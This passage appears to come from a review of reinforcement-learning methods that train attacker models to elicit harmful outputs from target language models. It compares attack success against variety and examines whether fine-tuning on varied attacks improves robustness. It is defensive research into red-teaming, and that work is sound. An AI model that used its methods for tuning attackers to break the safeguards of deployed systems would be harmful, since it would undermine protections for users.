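| 0.7 | 91.6% | 18 |
| 0.9 | 76.4% | 28 |

Neither success nor coverage rises or falls steadily with the weight, and the runs at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 are each worse on both measures than some other run. The students then added a penalty for returning to cells where recent attacks had mostly succeeded. At a weight of 0.5, this raised success to 85.6% and coverage to 32 cells, more than any fixed weight had reached. At a weight of 0.1, the same penalty reduced success to 0.2%. Each setting was run only once, so chance may explain much of this pattern. The results therefore show that the weight is an unreliable control, but they do not show that the frontier has a gap like the one in the example.

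### Success as a threshold

*DiveR-CT* (Zhao et al., AAAI 2025) replaces the fixed weight on success with a threshold. The attacker maximises its diversity rewards while keeping the judge's average score above a level d that the developer chooses. Zhao and colleagues argue that red teamers gain little from an answer that scores 0.96 for toxicity instead of 0.83, especially since the score partly reflects the judge's confidence. They also replace the curiosity method's weighted penalty for gibberish with a threshold.

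To train under such a condition, they add a multiplier λ, which is never negative:

reward = diversity rewards + λ × (judge's score − d).

The gibberish condition has its own multiplier. PPO trains the attacker on this reward, while a separate update adjusts λ. In its simplest form, that update is

new λ = λ + step size × (d − average score),

with zero as the minimum. When attacks fall short of the threshold, λ rises and success counts for more. When they exceed it, λ falls and the attacker can pursue variety.

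Suppose the judge scores a familiar prompt 0.95 and a new prompt 0.60, and their penalties for resembling earlier prompts are 1.60 and 0.25. At λ = 1, the familiar prompt's reward is −0.65 and the new prompt's is 0.35, leaving out d, which affects both equally. The attacker moves towards new prompts, and the average score may fall below d. If λ then rises above about 3.9, the familiar prompt has the higher reward again. Adjusting λ during training is a way to search for a suitable weight, which the developer would otherwise have to find by trial and error.

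The formula still rewards some successful attacks more than others. As long as λ is positive, a prompt that scores 0.96 gets a higher reward than one that scores 0.83, because the threshold applies to the average and not to each prompt. At any moment, the attacker is maximising a weighted sum, as the curiosity attacker does. With the three attackers in the earlier example, training could swing between the narrow and the broad one without settling on the middle one. The method's clearest advantage is that the weight adjusts itself to the target.

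### What the threshold achieved

Zhao and colleagues tuned the curiosity method's weight on toxicity so that its success rates roughly matched *DiveR-CT*'s. They kept the method's default weights for the diversity rewards and used their nearest-neighbour embedding bonus. The target was a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned to follow instructions. They trained each attacker three times, for the same number of updates. Higher scores mean more variety in every diversity column.

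| Attacker | Success rate | Self-BLEU diversity | Vendi score, words | Mean embedding distance | Vendi score, embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RL | 88.5% | 0.037 | 0.004 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| Curiosity, weight 1.0 | 86.8% | 0.570 | 0.526 | 0.360 | 0.076 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.9 | 86.9% | 0.746 | 0.728 | 0.378 | 0.110 |
| Curiosity, weight 0.4 | 69.2% | 0.802 | 0.559 | 0.363 | 0.084 |
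| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.7 | 68.6% | 0.834 | 0.964 | 0.391 | 0.123 |
| Curiosity, weight 0.3 | 44.4% | 0.829 | 0.767 | 0.355 | 0.083 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.5 | 48.5% | 0.843 | 0.969 | 0.402 | 0.128 |

*DiveR-CT* scored higher on diversity than the curiosity method in all twelve comparisons, though some of the gaps are no larger than the reported errors. Its success rate is also easier to control. Thresholds of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 gave success rates of 87%, 69% and 49%, with errors of less than one point. The curiosity method's errors grew from 1.3 points at the highest weight to 5.5 at the lowest.

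The trade-off between attack success and diversity changes along the frontier. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 reduced success by 18 points and raised the Vendi score for words from 0.728 to 0.964. Lowering it again to 0.5 reduced success by another 20 points but raised that score by only 0.005. The curiosity attacker lost 42 points of success with almost no increase in mean embedding distance, so its attacks changed much more in wording than in meaning.

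Part of the improvement comes from the new embedding bonus and part from the thresholds. The version with thresholds that still compared prompts with the whole history had a Vendi score for words of 0.896 at 69% success, against 0.559 for the curiosity method. Its embedding distance was also higher, though its self-BLEU diversity was slightly lower, so the thresholds helped on most measures even without the new bonus. Treating gibberish as a condition instead of a penalty made little difference.

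The close match between thresholds and success rates also suggests that the attacker gained the freedom to vary its attacks mainly by failing more often, rather than by finding many mildly harmful answers. If most successful attacks had scored a moderate 0.75, an average score of 0.7 would have required a success rate of over 90%. The actual rate was 69%, so most attacks probably scored close to 0 or 1.

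A threshold should also reduce the pressure to exploit the judge. Zhao and colleagues rescored the attacks with a classifier that was not used in training. Plain RL succeeded much less often according to this classifier, and the drop was generally larger for attackers with higher success rates. At each success level, *DiveR-CT* did better than the curiosity method. But this classifier is a weak check because it is a hate-speech detector built for Danish.

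With Llama Guard 2 as the judge during training, *DiveR-CT* again produced more varied attacks than the curiosity method at a similar success rate. Unlike the other two methods, it found attacks related to cybersecurity. On the Llama-2 and Llama-3 targets, the curiosity attacker's success fell sharply at its default weights, and *DiveR-CT* with a threshold of 0.6 was both more successful and more varied. The curiosity attacker's fixed weight had left it well short of the best achievable trade-off between success and diversity.

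### Six attackers with 1,024 attempts each

Kwon and colleagues compared a wider range of methods, with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct as the target and Llama Guard 3 as the judge. The table shows their average counts and success rates over three trials, and the number of successes those rates imply.

| Attacker | Distinct successes | Success rate | Successes | Successes per distinct attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
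| PPO | 3 | 91.7% | 939 | 313 |
| PPO with curiosity bonuses | 4 | 36.8% | 376 | 94 |
| GFlowNet | 18 | 93.8% | 960 | 54 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 33 | 66.1% | 677 | 21 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 75 | 7.4% | 75 | 1 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 134 | 92.6% | 948 | 7 |

Only the two GFlowNets are on the frontier, and their success rates differ by one point, which is less than the variation between trials. Stable-GFlowNet therefore has over seven times as many distinct successes as the standard GFlowNet with almost no loss in success rate. It also took about as long to train, at 4.4 seconds per step compared with 4.7. The curiosity bonuses lowered PPO's success rate by 55 points and added one distinct attack. This contradicts the large gains in Zhao and colleagues' comparison, perhaps because the bonus weights suited a different target.

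In Kwon and colleagues' experiments, an untrained attacker given a few examples found more distinct attacks than PPO did, despite its low success rate. It succeeded in about 26 of 1,024 attempts (2.5%), and 21 of those successes were distinct.

All of Jailbreak-R1's roughly 75 successful attacks were distinct, so the table does not show how many distinct attacks it would find with more attempts. If every further success were also distinct, it would match Stable-GFlowNet's 134 after about 1,820 attempts. It would need more than that, because repeats would become more common as the collection grew.

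The comparison is also uneven. Jailbreak-R1 was trained against eight models, and Kwon and colleagues ran the published version without retraining it on their target because of the compute required. It has 8 billion parameters, more than any of the other attackers. Kwon and colleagues describe it as a robust baseline, not a direct comparison.

The gap narrows on models that Stable-GFlowNet did not train against. Against Gemma3-4B-Instruct, Stable-GFlowNet succeeded 15% of the time and had 35 distinct successes, compared with 3% and 31 for Jailbreak-R1. Against Llama3.2-3B-Instruct, Stable-GFlowNet had 52 distinct successes and Jailbreak-R1 had 46. Both differences in distinct successes are within the variation between trials. The untrained attacker with examples had 24 distinct successes against Gemma and 30 against Llama. Much of Stable-GFlowNet's advantage therefore comes from training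 on the target, and an attacker on the frontier for one model may not be on the frontier for another.

Rainbow Teaming's position is uncertain because its 66% success rate implies 677 successes, but Kwon and colleagues list only 38, in 33 clusters, in their comparison of clustering methods. If the smaller number is right, Rainbow Teaming succeeded less than 4% of the time, and its cluster count was also close to the maximum, since 38 successes can form at most 38 clusters.

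### Attackers that gain on both

Some methods try to improve diversity and success in separate stages. *ToxiPrompt* (Lee and Lee, 2026) ignores toxicity in its first stage and fine-tunes Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write prompts that differ from the rest of the batch in wording and embedding. A text-diffusion model then paraphrases the prompts, and the most novel versions become the starting points for the next stage.

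In that stage, the target answers each prompt several times, and the attacker's reward depends on the most toxic answer:

toxicity reward = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (highest toxicity − τ))).

The threshold τ rises during training, and a sets how sharply the reward increases around it. With a = 10 and τ = 0.5, a toxicity of 0.80 maps to 0.95 and a toxicity of 0.95 maps to 0.99, so strong successes score almost equally. Zhao and colleagues wanted this, but their average condition does not guarantee it. Part of the reward still depends on novelty. A KL penalty, which weakens over time, keeps the attacker close to its first-stage version.

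Lee and Lee choose the final version by the harmonic mean of diversity D and toxicity T:

harmonic mean = 2DT / (D + T).

The harmonic mean gives an attacker with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 a combined score of 0.18, and one with 0.5 on both a score of 0.5, although their ordinary averages are the same. It penalizes attackers that are strong on only one measure, but it also fixes how much a gain on one measure offsets a loss on the other, and a given developer may want a different trade-off.

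The table compares *ToxiPrompt* with four other attackers. GBRT adjusts prompts using gradients, and CALM is a later version of the curiosity method. The harmonic mean combines toxicity with 1 − self-BLEU.

| Attacker | Self-BLEU (lower = more varied) | Toxicity | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | 0.466 | 0.158 | 0.244 |
| GBRT | 0.403 | 0.467 | 0.524 |
| GFlowNet | 0.433 | 0.568 | 0.567 |
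| CALM | 0.232 | 0.610 | 0.680 |
| *ToxiPrompt* | 0.030 | 0.651 | 0.779 |

*ToxiPrompt* beats the other four methods on these measures. When Lee and Lee removed individual parts of the method, both diversity and toxicity fell. Three people rated 20 answers per method, drawn from the 30 most harmful, and gave *ToxiPrompt* an average harmfulness of 0.85, compared with 0.52 for CALM.

The evidence for variety is weaker, because self-BLEU measures only wording, which paraphrasing changes directly. Some of the printed attacks also mix languages, which reduces word overlap. The toxicity figure comes from the worst of several answers, so it is not a success rate. *ToxiPrompt* also generates several candidates at test time and keeps the most toxic one that is novel enough, which may account for some of its lead.

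Padmakumar and colleagues found that trained attackers with higher success rates also produced more varied attacks. They trained Qwen3-8B as an attacker on goals such as insults and profanity, with generated examples and disguises in its instructions. Their best attacker succeeded 85% of the time on these goals, compared with 34% for the untrained model. On new goals such as generating malware, it succeeded 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the untrained model.

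They measured variety by the average embedding similarity among successful attacks on the same goal. The more successful trained attackers also wrote more varied attacks, though the untrained model's successful attacks were slightly more varied than those of the best trained attackers. The comparison covers only a few attackers, and success and variety may both have risen because the better attackers made fuller use of the examples and disguises in their instructions.

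Padmakumar and colleagues gave their diversity reward the same weight as the success reward. It improved some runs and made others collapse. An improved run against Qwen3-8B still lost a little success on the training goals. A collapsed run against Gemma-3-12b-it used the settings that had worked best without the diversity reward. The researchers suggest that other weights might prevent collapse, but they lacked the computing power to test them.

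The reward may also be at fault, because it compares each attack with a fixed set that the untrained model wrote, not with the attacker's own recent attacks. An attacker could therefore earn the full reward by repeating one attack that looks unlike anything in the fixed set.

### Measurement and training data

A varied attacker with a low success rate can still be useful for measurement, since the developer can run it for longer, but the judge's errors matter more when few attacks succeed. Suppose the judge wrongly counts 1% of failed attacks as successes. In 1,024 attempts, an attacker with a 7% success rate would have about ten false successes, more than a tenth of its recorded total, while an attacker with a 93% success rate would have about one. The developer should check a low-success attacker's results by hand or with another judge.

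A developer collecting training data needs a higher success rate, because safety fine-tuning generally uses only the attacks that worked. At Jailbreak-R1's rate, collecting 1,000 successful attacks would take about 13,600 attempts, compared with about 1,080 at Stable-GFlowNet's. The successful attacks also need to differ from one another, since only three of PPO's 939 would remain after the developer removed near-copies. Among the *DiveR-CT* attackers, the threshold of 0.7 looks like the best compromise, because a lower one reduced success by another 20 points and added very little variety. Zhao and colleagues used the attackers trained at that threshold to build their fine-tuning data.

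## Whether diverse attacks make safety fine-tuning more robust

The argument for training on varied attacks is that safety fine-tuning protects a target mainly against attacks similar to those it trained on. A varied set covers more of the attacks people might try, so a target trained on it should resist more attacks, including some the red team never found. Zhao and colleagues make the same point about data in general, arguing that broad training data lets a model interpolate between situations it knows instead of having to extrapolate from a narrow set.

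### What the argument assumes

Suppose ten strategies work equally well against a target, and a developer has 1,000 successful attacks for fine-tuning. A narrow set contains 500 attacks for each of two strategies, and a varied set contains 100 for each of the ten. Suppose also that the target learns to refuse 90% of a strategy's attacks from 100 examples and 99% from 500, and that learning to refuse one strategy does not help with the others. The target then refuses about 20% of attacks spread evenly over the ten strategies if it is trained on the narrow set, and 90% if it is trained on the varied set.

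The advantage is largest when both assumptions hold, that is, when protection does not spread far between strategies and a few examples of each are enough. If the target learns from two strategies to recognise the underlying harmful request, it will also refuse the other eight, and the narrow set protects it almost as well as the varied one. If the target learns slowly, so that 100 examples of a strategy teach it to refuse only 10% of those attacks, the varied set protects it against 10% of all attacks and the narrow set still protects it against 20%.

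The set of attacks must also vary in technique, not just in topic. A target that has learned to refuse plain requests for a hundred different harms may still answer any of them when the attacker presents the request as fiction.

### The cross-attack test

Researchers usually test the argument by pairing each method's attacks with refusals, fine-tuning a separate copy of the target on each method's collection, and then attacking every copy with every method's attacks. If method A's attacks still work on the copy trained on B's attacks, but B's fail on the copy trained on A's, then A's collection seems to cover most of B's as well as attacks that B's lacks.

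Lee and colleagues ran this test on Gemma-2b-it. They took 1,024 prompts from each method, apparently whether or not they had worked, and instructed the target to refuse them. They then fine-tuned it on the resulting refusals with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over five runs.

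| Target fine-tuned on prompts from | Five examples, no training | Policy gradient | GFlowNet stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original target) | 18.3 | 98.5 | 11.6 | 85.2 |
| Starting model | 18.5 | 0.0 | 11.9 | 92.3 |
| Five examples, no training | 15.2 | 0.0 | 10.8 | 82.5 |
| Policy gradient | 17.2 | 0.0 | 11.1 | 81.1 |
| GFlowNet stage only | 17.7 | 0.0 | 11.1 | 88.1 |
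| Both stages | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 3.8 |

Only the prompts from the full two-stage method gave broad protection. The evidence comes from two attackers whose success rates fell from 18.3% to 1.7% and from 11.6% to 0.7%. The fine-tuned target also resisted attacks from other RL methods, as Lee and colleagues report, but that result is not very informative. The policy-gradient attacker's single prompt failed against every fine-tuned target, including one trained on the starting model's prompts, only 4% of which had worked. PPO with novelty bonuses, which the table leaves out, had no successful attacks even before fine-tuning.

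### Results that favour the more varied attacker

Yun and colleagues repeated the test on four targets, with three runs for each. The next table shows how often attacks from the GFlowNet and from Active Attacks succeeded, calculated from the paper's reported defence rates.

| Target fine-tuned on attacks from | GFlowNet attacks, average of four targets | Active Attacks, average of four targets | Active Attacks, Qwen2.5-1.5B only |
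|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original target) | 96.6% | 88.8% | 77.4% |
| Policy gradient | 37.2% | 55.0% | 26.5% |
| PPO with novelty bonus | 39.2% | 48.5% | 23.2% |
| GFlowNet | 2.1% | 28.1% | 31.3% |
| Active Attacks | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.8% |

On average, targets fine-tuned on a more varied attacker's prompts resisted Active Attacks better. Yun and colleagues emphasise the result for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, where 31.28% of Active Attacks' prompts worked on the target fine-tuned on GFlowNet attacks, while 0.07% of the GFlowNet's prompts worked on the target fine-tuned on Active Attacks. They describe this as a gain of more than 400 times, but the ratio means little, because 0.07% is about two of the 3,072 prompts in three runs, and two more successes would have halved the ratio. The 31.28% is also uncertain, with a standard deviation of 25.5 percentage points. Fine-tuning this target on the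 repetitive policy-gradient attacks protected it slightly better than fine-tuning it on the GFlowNet's, though the difference is well within the variation between runs.

The asymmetry is more reliable than its size. On the other three targets, Active Attacks succeeded 24%, 26% and 31% of the time against models fine-tuned on GFlowNet attacks, while GFlowNet attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time against models fine-tuned on attacks from Active Attacks.

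Kwon and colleagues found a similar asymmetry for Stable-GFlowNet. They used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct as the target and added two public collections of harmful requests to every fine-tuning set. Each column of the table shows one version of the target, and each figure is the percentage of 1,024 attacks that succeeded.

| Attacks from | Original target | Fine-tuned on GFlowNet | Fine-tuned on Jailbreak-R1 | Fine-tuned on Rainbow Teaming | Fine-tuned on Stable-GFlowNet |
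|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFlowNet | 93.75 | 4.69 | 19.86 | 64.13 | 0.03 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 7.36 | 2.96 | 0.26 | 4.82 | 0.55 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 66.11 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 1.76 | 0.23 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.55 | 22.53 | 56.25 | 83.24 | 0.75 |

Stable-GFlowNet still produced 43 distinct successful attacks against the target fine-tuned on GFlowNet attacks and 110 against the one fine-tuned on Rainbow Teaming's attacks, compared with 134 against the original target. But Rainbow Teaming's attacks almost never worked on a fine-tuned target. Kwon and colleagues attribute this to its fixed grid, which confines its attacks to topics and styles that the target has already learned to refuse.

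These raw percentages reflect both the strength of the attacks and the weakness of the defence. Against the target fine-tuned on GFlowNet attacks, Jailbreak-R1 succeeded 2.96% of the time, down from 7.36% before fine-tuning, while Stable-GFlowNet succeeded 22.53% of the time. Jailbreak-R1 kept 40% of its original success rate and Stable-GFlowNet kept 24%. By this measure, fine-tuning on GFlowNet attacks did less to stop Jailbreak-R1 than to stop Stable-GFlowNet. This would be expected if fine-tuning protects best against attacks similar to those it used, since both GFlowNet attackers started from the same small model and the same examples.

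### Success, harm and resemblance

The cross-attack test helps a developer choose an attacker. If 1,024 attempts with Stable-GFlowNet give a better fine-tuning set than 1,024 with a rival, the developer may not need to know why. The test is much weaker evidence that diversity causes the improvement, because the collections of attacks also differ in other ways.

Attack sets often differ most in their success rate. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the two-stage set contained about 870 successful attacks, and the set from the GFlowNet stage alone contained about 120. Fine-tuning on the set with fewer successes did not protect the target even against new attacks from the same attacker, which succeeded 11.6% of the time before and 11.1% after. This also goes against the first step of the argument, since the target had trained on attacks very similar to the ones that then succeeded. The failed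 prompts perhaps taught it little, because it was already refusing them or they were harmless.

Kwon and colleagues tried to even out the sets by copying attacks from the less successful methods until each set had roughly 900 prompts. This equalises the amount of training but not the number of different attacks. Jailbreak-R1's 75 or so successes would each appear about 12 times, and if Rainbow Teaming really had only 38, each would appear about 24 times. The targets fine-tuned on those sets may have failed because they saw few different examples rather than because the examples were too alike.

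The number of distinct attacks in a fine-tuning set does not predict how well the set protects a model. The GFlowNet's successful attacks formed 18 clusters, compared with 33 for Rainbow Teaming and 75 for Jailbreak-R1. But fine-tuning on the GFlowNet's attacks gave the best protection against Stable-GFlowNet, which succeeded 23% of the time, compared with 83% after fine-tuning on Rainbow Teaming's attacks and 56% after fine-tuning on Jailbreak-R1's. The GFlowNet had far more successful attacks, and they came from an attacker similar to Stable-GFlowNet. Either of these could outweigh the lack of variety.

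Attack sets also differ in the range of harms they cover. In Yun and colleagues' examples, the GFlowNet's attacks cover one hazard category and those from Active Attacks cover six. A target trained on examples of hate speech and violence should refuse more of them than one trained only on requests for private information. A developer could get this benefit of diversity from a list of goals, without changing how the attacker learns. The range of harms also doesn't fully explain how well a set protects, because Jailbreak-R1 and Stable-GFlowNet both reached seven harm categories in Kwon and colleagues' test, yet their attack sets gave very different levels of protection.

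Active Attacks also has an advantage that has little to do with variety. After the first round, each of its attackers trains against a target already fine-tuned on GFlowNet attacks, so its collection includes attacks selected for beating the same kind of defence it faces in the cross-attack test.

Zhao and colleagues' comparison comes closer to isolating diversity. They report that fine-tuning on prompts from *DiveR-CT* made targets safer than fine-tuning on the baselines' prompts. In the main experiment, the *DiveR-CT* attackers that produced this data were matched with a curiosity attacker that succeeded about as often but was less varied on most measures. Prompt sets from two such attackers would contain about the same number of successful attacks, so a difference in protection would be easier to attribute to variety. But the two methods reward different things, so their attacks may also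 differ in severity or subject.

### Refusing too much

A target that refused every request would get a perfect score on the cross-attack test. All three GFlowNet studies fine-tune the target on attacks that are each paired with a refusal, and none describes adding harmless requests with helpful answers. Kwon and colleagues describe the refusal as a stock sentence saying the model cannot fulfil the request, although they state in their appendix that another model wrote the refusals.

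All three studies check that fine-tuning did not damage general ability. Lee and colleagues' target changed by at most 1.1 percentage points on six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and Yun and colleagues' target did slightly better on five of six. Kwon and colleagues report that accuracy on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, was 60.4% before fine-tuning and 60.1% or 60.2% afterwards. They take this as evidence that the model does not refuse everything. The scores do rule out a total collapse, but exam questions are unlike attacks, so a model could refuse every question about chemicals, locks or other people's addresses and still do as well on MMLU.

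One of Yun and colleagues' results suggests this is a real possibility. The policy-gradient attacker for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct kept asking how to get into a secure network, in almost the same words. After fine-tuning on these near-copies, the target withstood 88% of the GFlowNet's attacks, up from 9%, even though the GFlowNet's printed examples ask something different, where particular people live. The target may have learned to recognise harmful intentions in general, or to refuse any short question that asks for a method. Only a test with harmless questions could distinguish the two.

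The attack collections also contain some harmless requests, which a target should answer. Besides the question about treating tetanus, Yun and colleagues' examples include a request for help keeping other people off one's own network and a question about Spanish law on assault. Each counts as an attack in a new category, which makes the collection look more varied, but fine-tuning on it teaches the target to refuse a reasonable request. A varied attacker that searches near the boundary of what its judge considers harmful may collect more of these requests than a narrow one does.

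Developers can reduce the risk of over-refusal by including harmless examples in the training data. *WildTeaming at Scale* (Jiang, Rao and colleagues, 2024) describes a public dataset built this way. Jiang and colleagues searched logs of real conversations between people and chatbots, found about 5,700 clusters of jailbreak tactics, and combined tactics to make new attacks. The resulting 262,000 examples pair plain and disguised harmful requests with harmless requests that resemble them. They report that all of these components helped produce a model that refuses attacks without refusing too many other requests. The WildJailbreak collection, which was among those used to test AdvGRPO's targets, comes from this project.

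These tactics come from users whom nobody had asked to break the system, so their variety does not depend on what an RL attacker happens to find or what its judge rewards. But the results concern the mixture of plain, disguised, harmful and harmless requests, so they do not show how much protection a target would lose if it trained on the same number of attacks with fewer tactics.

Bullwinkel and colleagues' comparison of co-trained targets shows why testing on harmless requests matters. AdvGame's target looked like the best defence on the attack collections, but it refused far more harmless requests than AdvGRPO's did.

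### Attacks and judges that stay the same

In the cross-attack test, attackers normally train against the original target, or in Active Attacks against versions of the target updated by that method. They don't train further against the fine-tuned copy they attack. The results therefore show whether existing attacks still work on that copy, but not how well it would resist someone searching for new ones.

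Testing a target only on old attacks can greatly overstate its robustness. Yun and colleagues' GFlowNet-trained target withstood nearly all of the GFlowNet's own attacks but only 69% of those from Active Attacks. During the training of Active Attacks, new attackers also kept finding weaknesses in targets that had already trained on earlier collections of attacks. The final target withstood 99% of all known attacks but was never tested against a new attacker. AdvGRPO's target likewise remained weak against unfamiliar persona jailbreaks.

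This problem also affects larger models. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned nine other models, with up to 70 billion parameters, on prompts that attackers had found against the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. After fine-tuning on Active Attacks' prompts, every model withstood at least 97% of attacks on average. But the test attacks also came from attackers trained on the small Qwen model, so the result shows that the larger models learned to refuse attacks on a small model, not that they withstand attacks designed for them. The average also overstates how well every method works, because it covers six attackers, two of which failed about 98% of the time against the small target models before fine-tuning.

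In the same experiment, fine-tuning on the GFlowNet's prompts did little for several of the larger models. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct withstood 62% of attacks after fine-tuning on them, compared with 76% after fine-tuning on prompts from an untrained attacker shown five examples. The untrained attacker's prompts also gave better results for the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions, though results varied by about 8 to 17 points between runs. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, by contrast, withstood 99.7% of attacks after fine-tuning on the GFlowNet's prompts and 99.3% after fine-tuning on those from Active Attacks.

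The judge is usually the same throughout as well. Lee and colleagues used Llama Guard both to reward the attacker and to grade the repaired targets, and the other two studies each used a later version for both. If the judge misses some kinds of harmful answers, the attacker gets no reward for eliciting them, so few of those attacks enter the fine-tuning set. The judge then misses the same kinds of answers from the repaired target, so the weakness never appears in the results. Kwon and colleagues rescored attacks with a second classifier, but only attacks on the original target.

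A judge can also score harmless responses as harmful. When Lee and colleagues trained an attacker with a hate-speech classifier as judge, it learned to ask for ways to harm made-up groups of people. Llama-2-7b-chat refused, but the classifier gave its refusals toxicity scores between 0.72 and 0.96, while Llama Guard gave them at most 0.02. Fine-tuning on such attacks would teach the target nothing new, since it was already refusing them.

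### An experiment that would isolate diversity

A decisive experiment would vary only the diversity of the fine-tuning attacks. The developer would use several methods to collect a large pool of successful attacks on one target, and keep only those that a second judge also counts as successful. The developer would then build sets of 1,000 different attacks from this pool, with each set using one, two, five or ten strategies. Every set would have the same mix of harms, attacks of similar length and the same share of attacks from each method, as far as the pool allows. A separate series could keep the strategies fixed and vary the number of harms.

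Several versions of each narrow set would be necessary, each using a different strategy, because one strategy may simply teach the target more than another. Every set would also include the same harmless requests with helpful answers. After fine-tuning a copy of the target on each set, the developer would measure three things:

- success of attacks that use strategies left out of every set;
- the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the target answers;
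- success of new attackers, trained from the starting model against each repaired target with the same number of queries.

If the varied sets protect better only against the strategies they include, diversity helps just by covering more attacks in advance. If they also protect better against the strategies left out, the target has learned something more general. If the new attackers succeed equally often against every repaired target, even a varied set has only changed which attacks work, though the attackers may still take longer to find them against some targets than others.

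The experiment would also need more runs than the existing studies used. With a standard deviation of 25 points between runs, as in Yun and colleagues' main result, a developer would need about 100 runs per set to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference at the 5% significance level. Detecting a 30-point difference would take about 11. With the standard deviation of 8 points in Kwon and colleagues' corresponding result, about ten runs per set would be enough to detect a ten-point difference. Their attacker trains in two to two and a half hours on four consumer graphics cards, so training ten new attackers for each of four sets would take up to 100 hours on that equipment.
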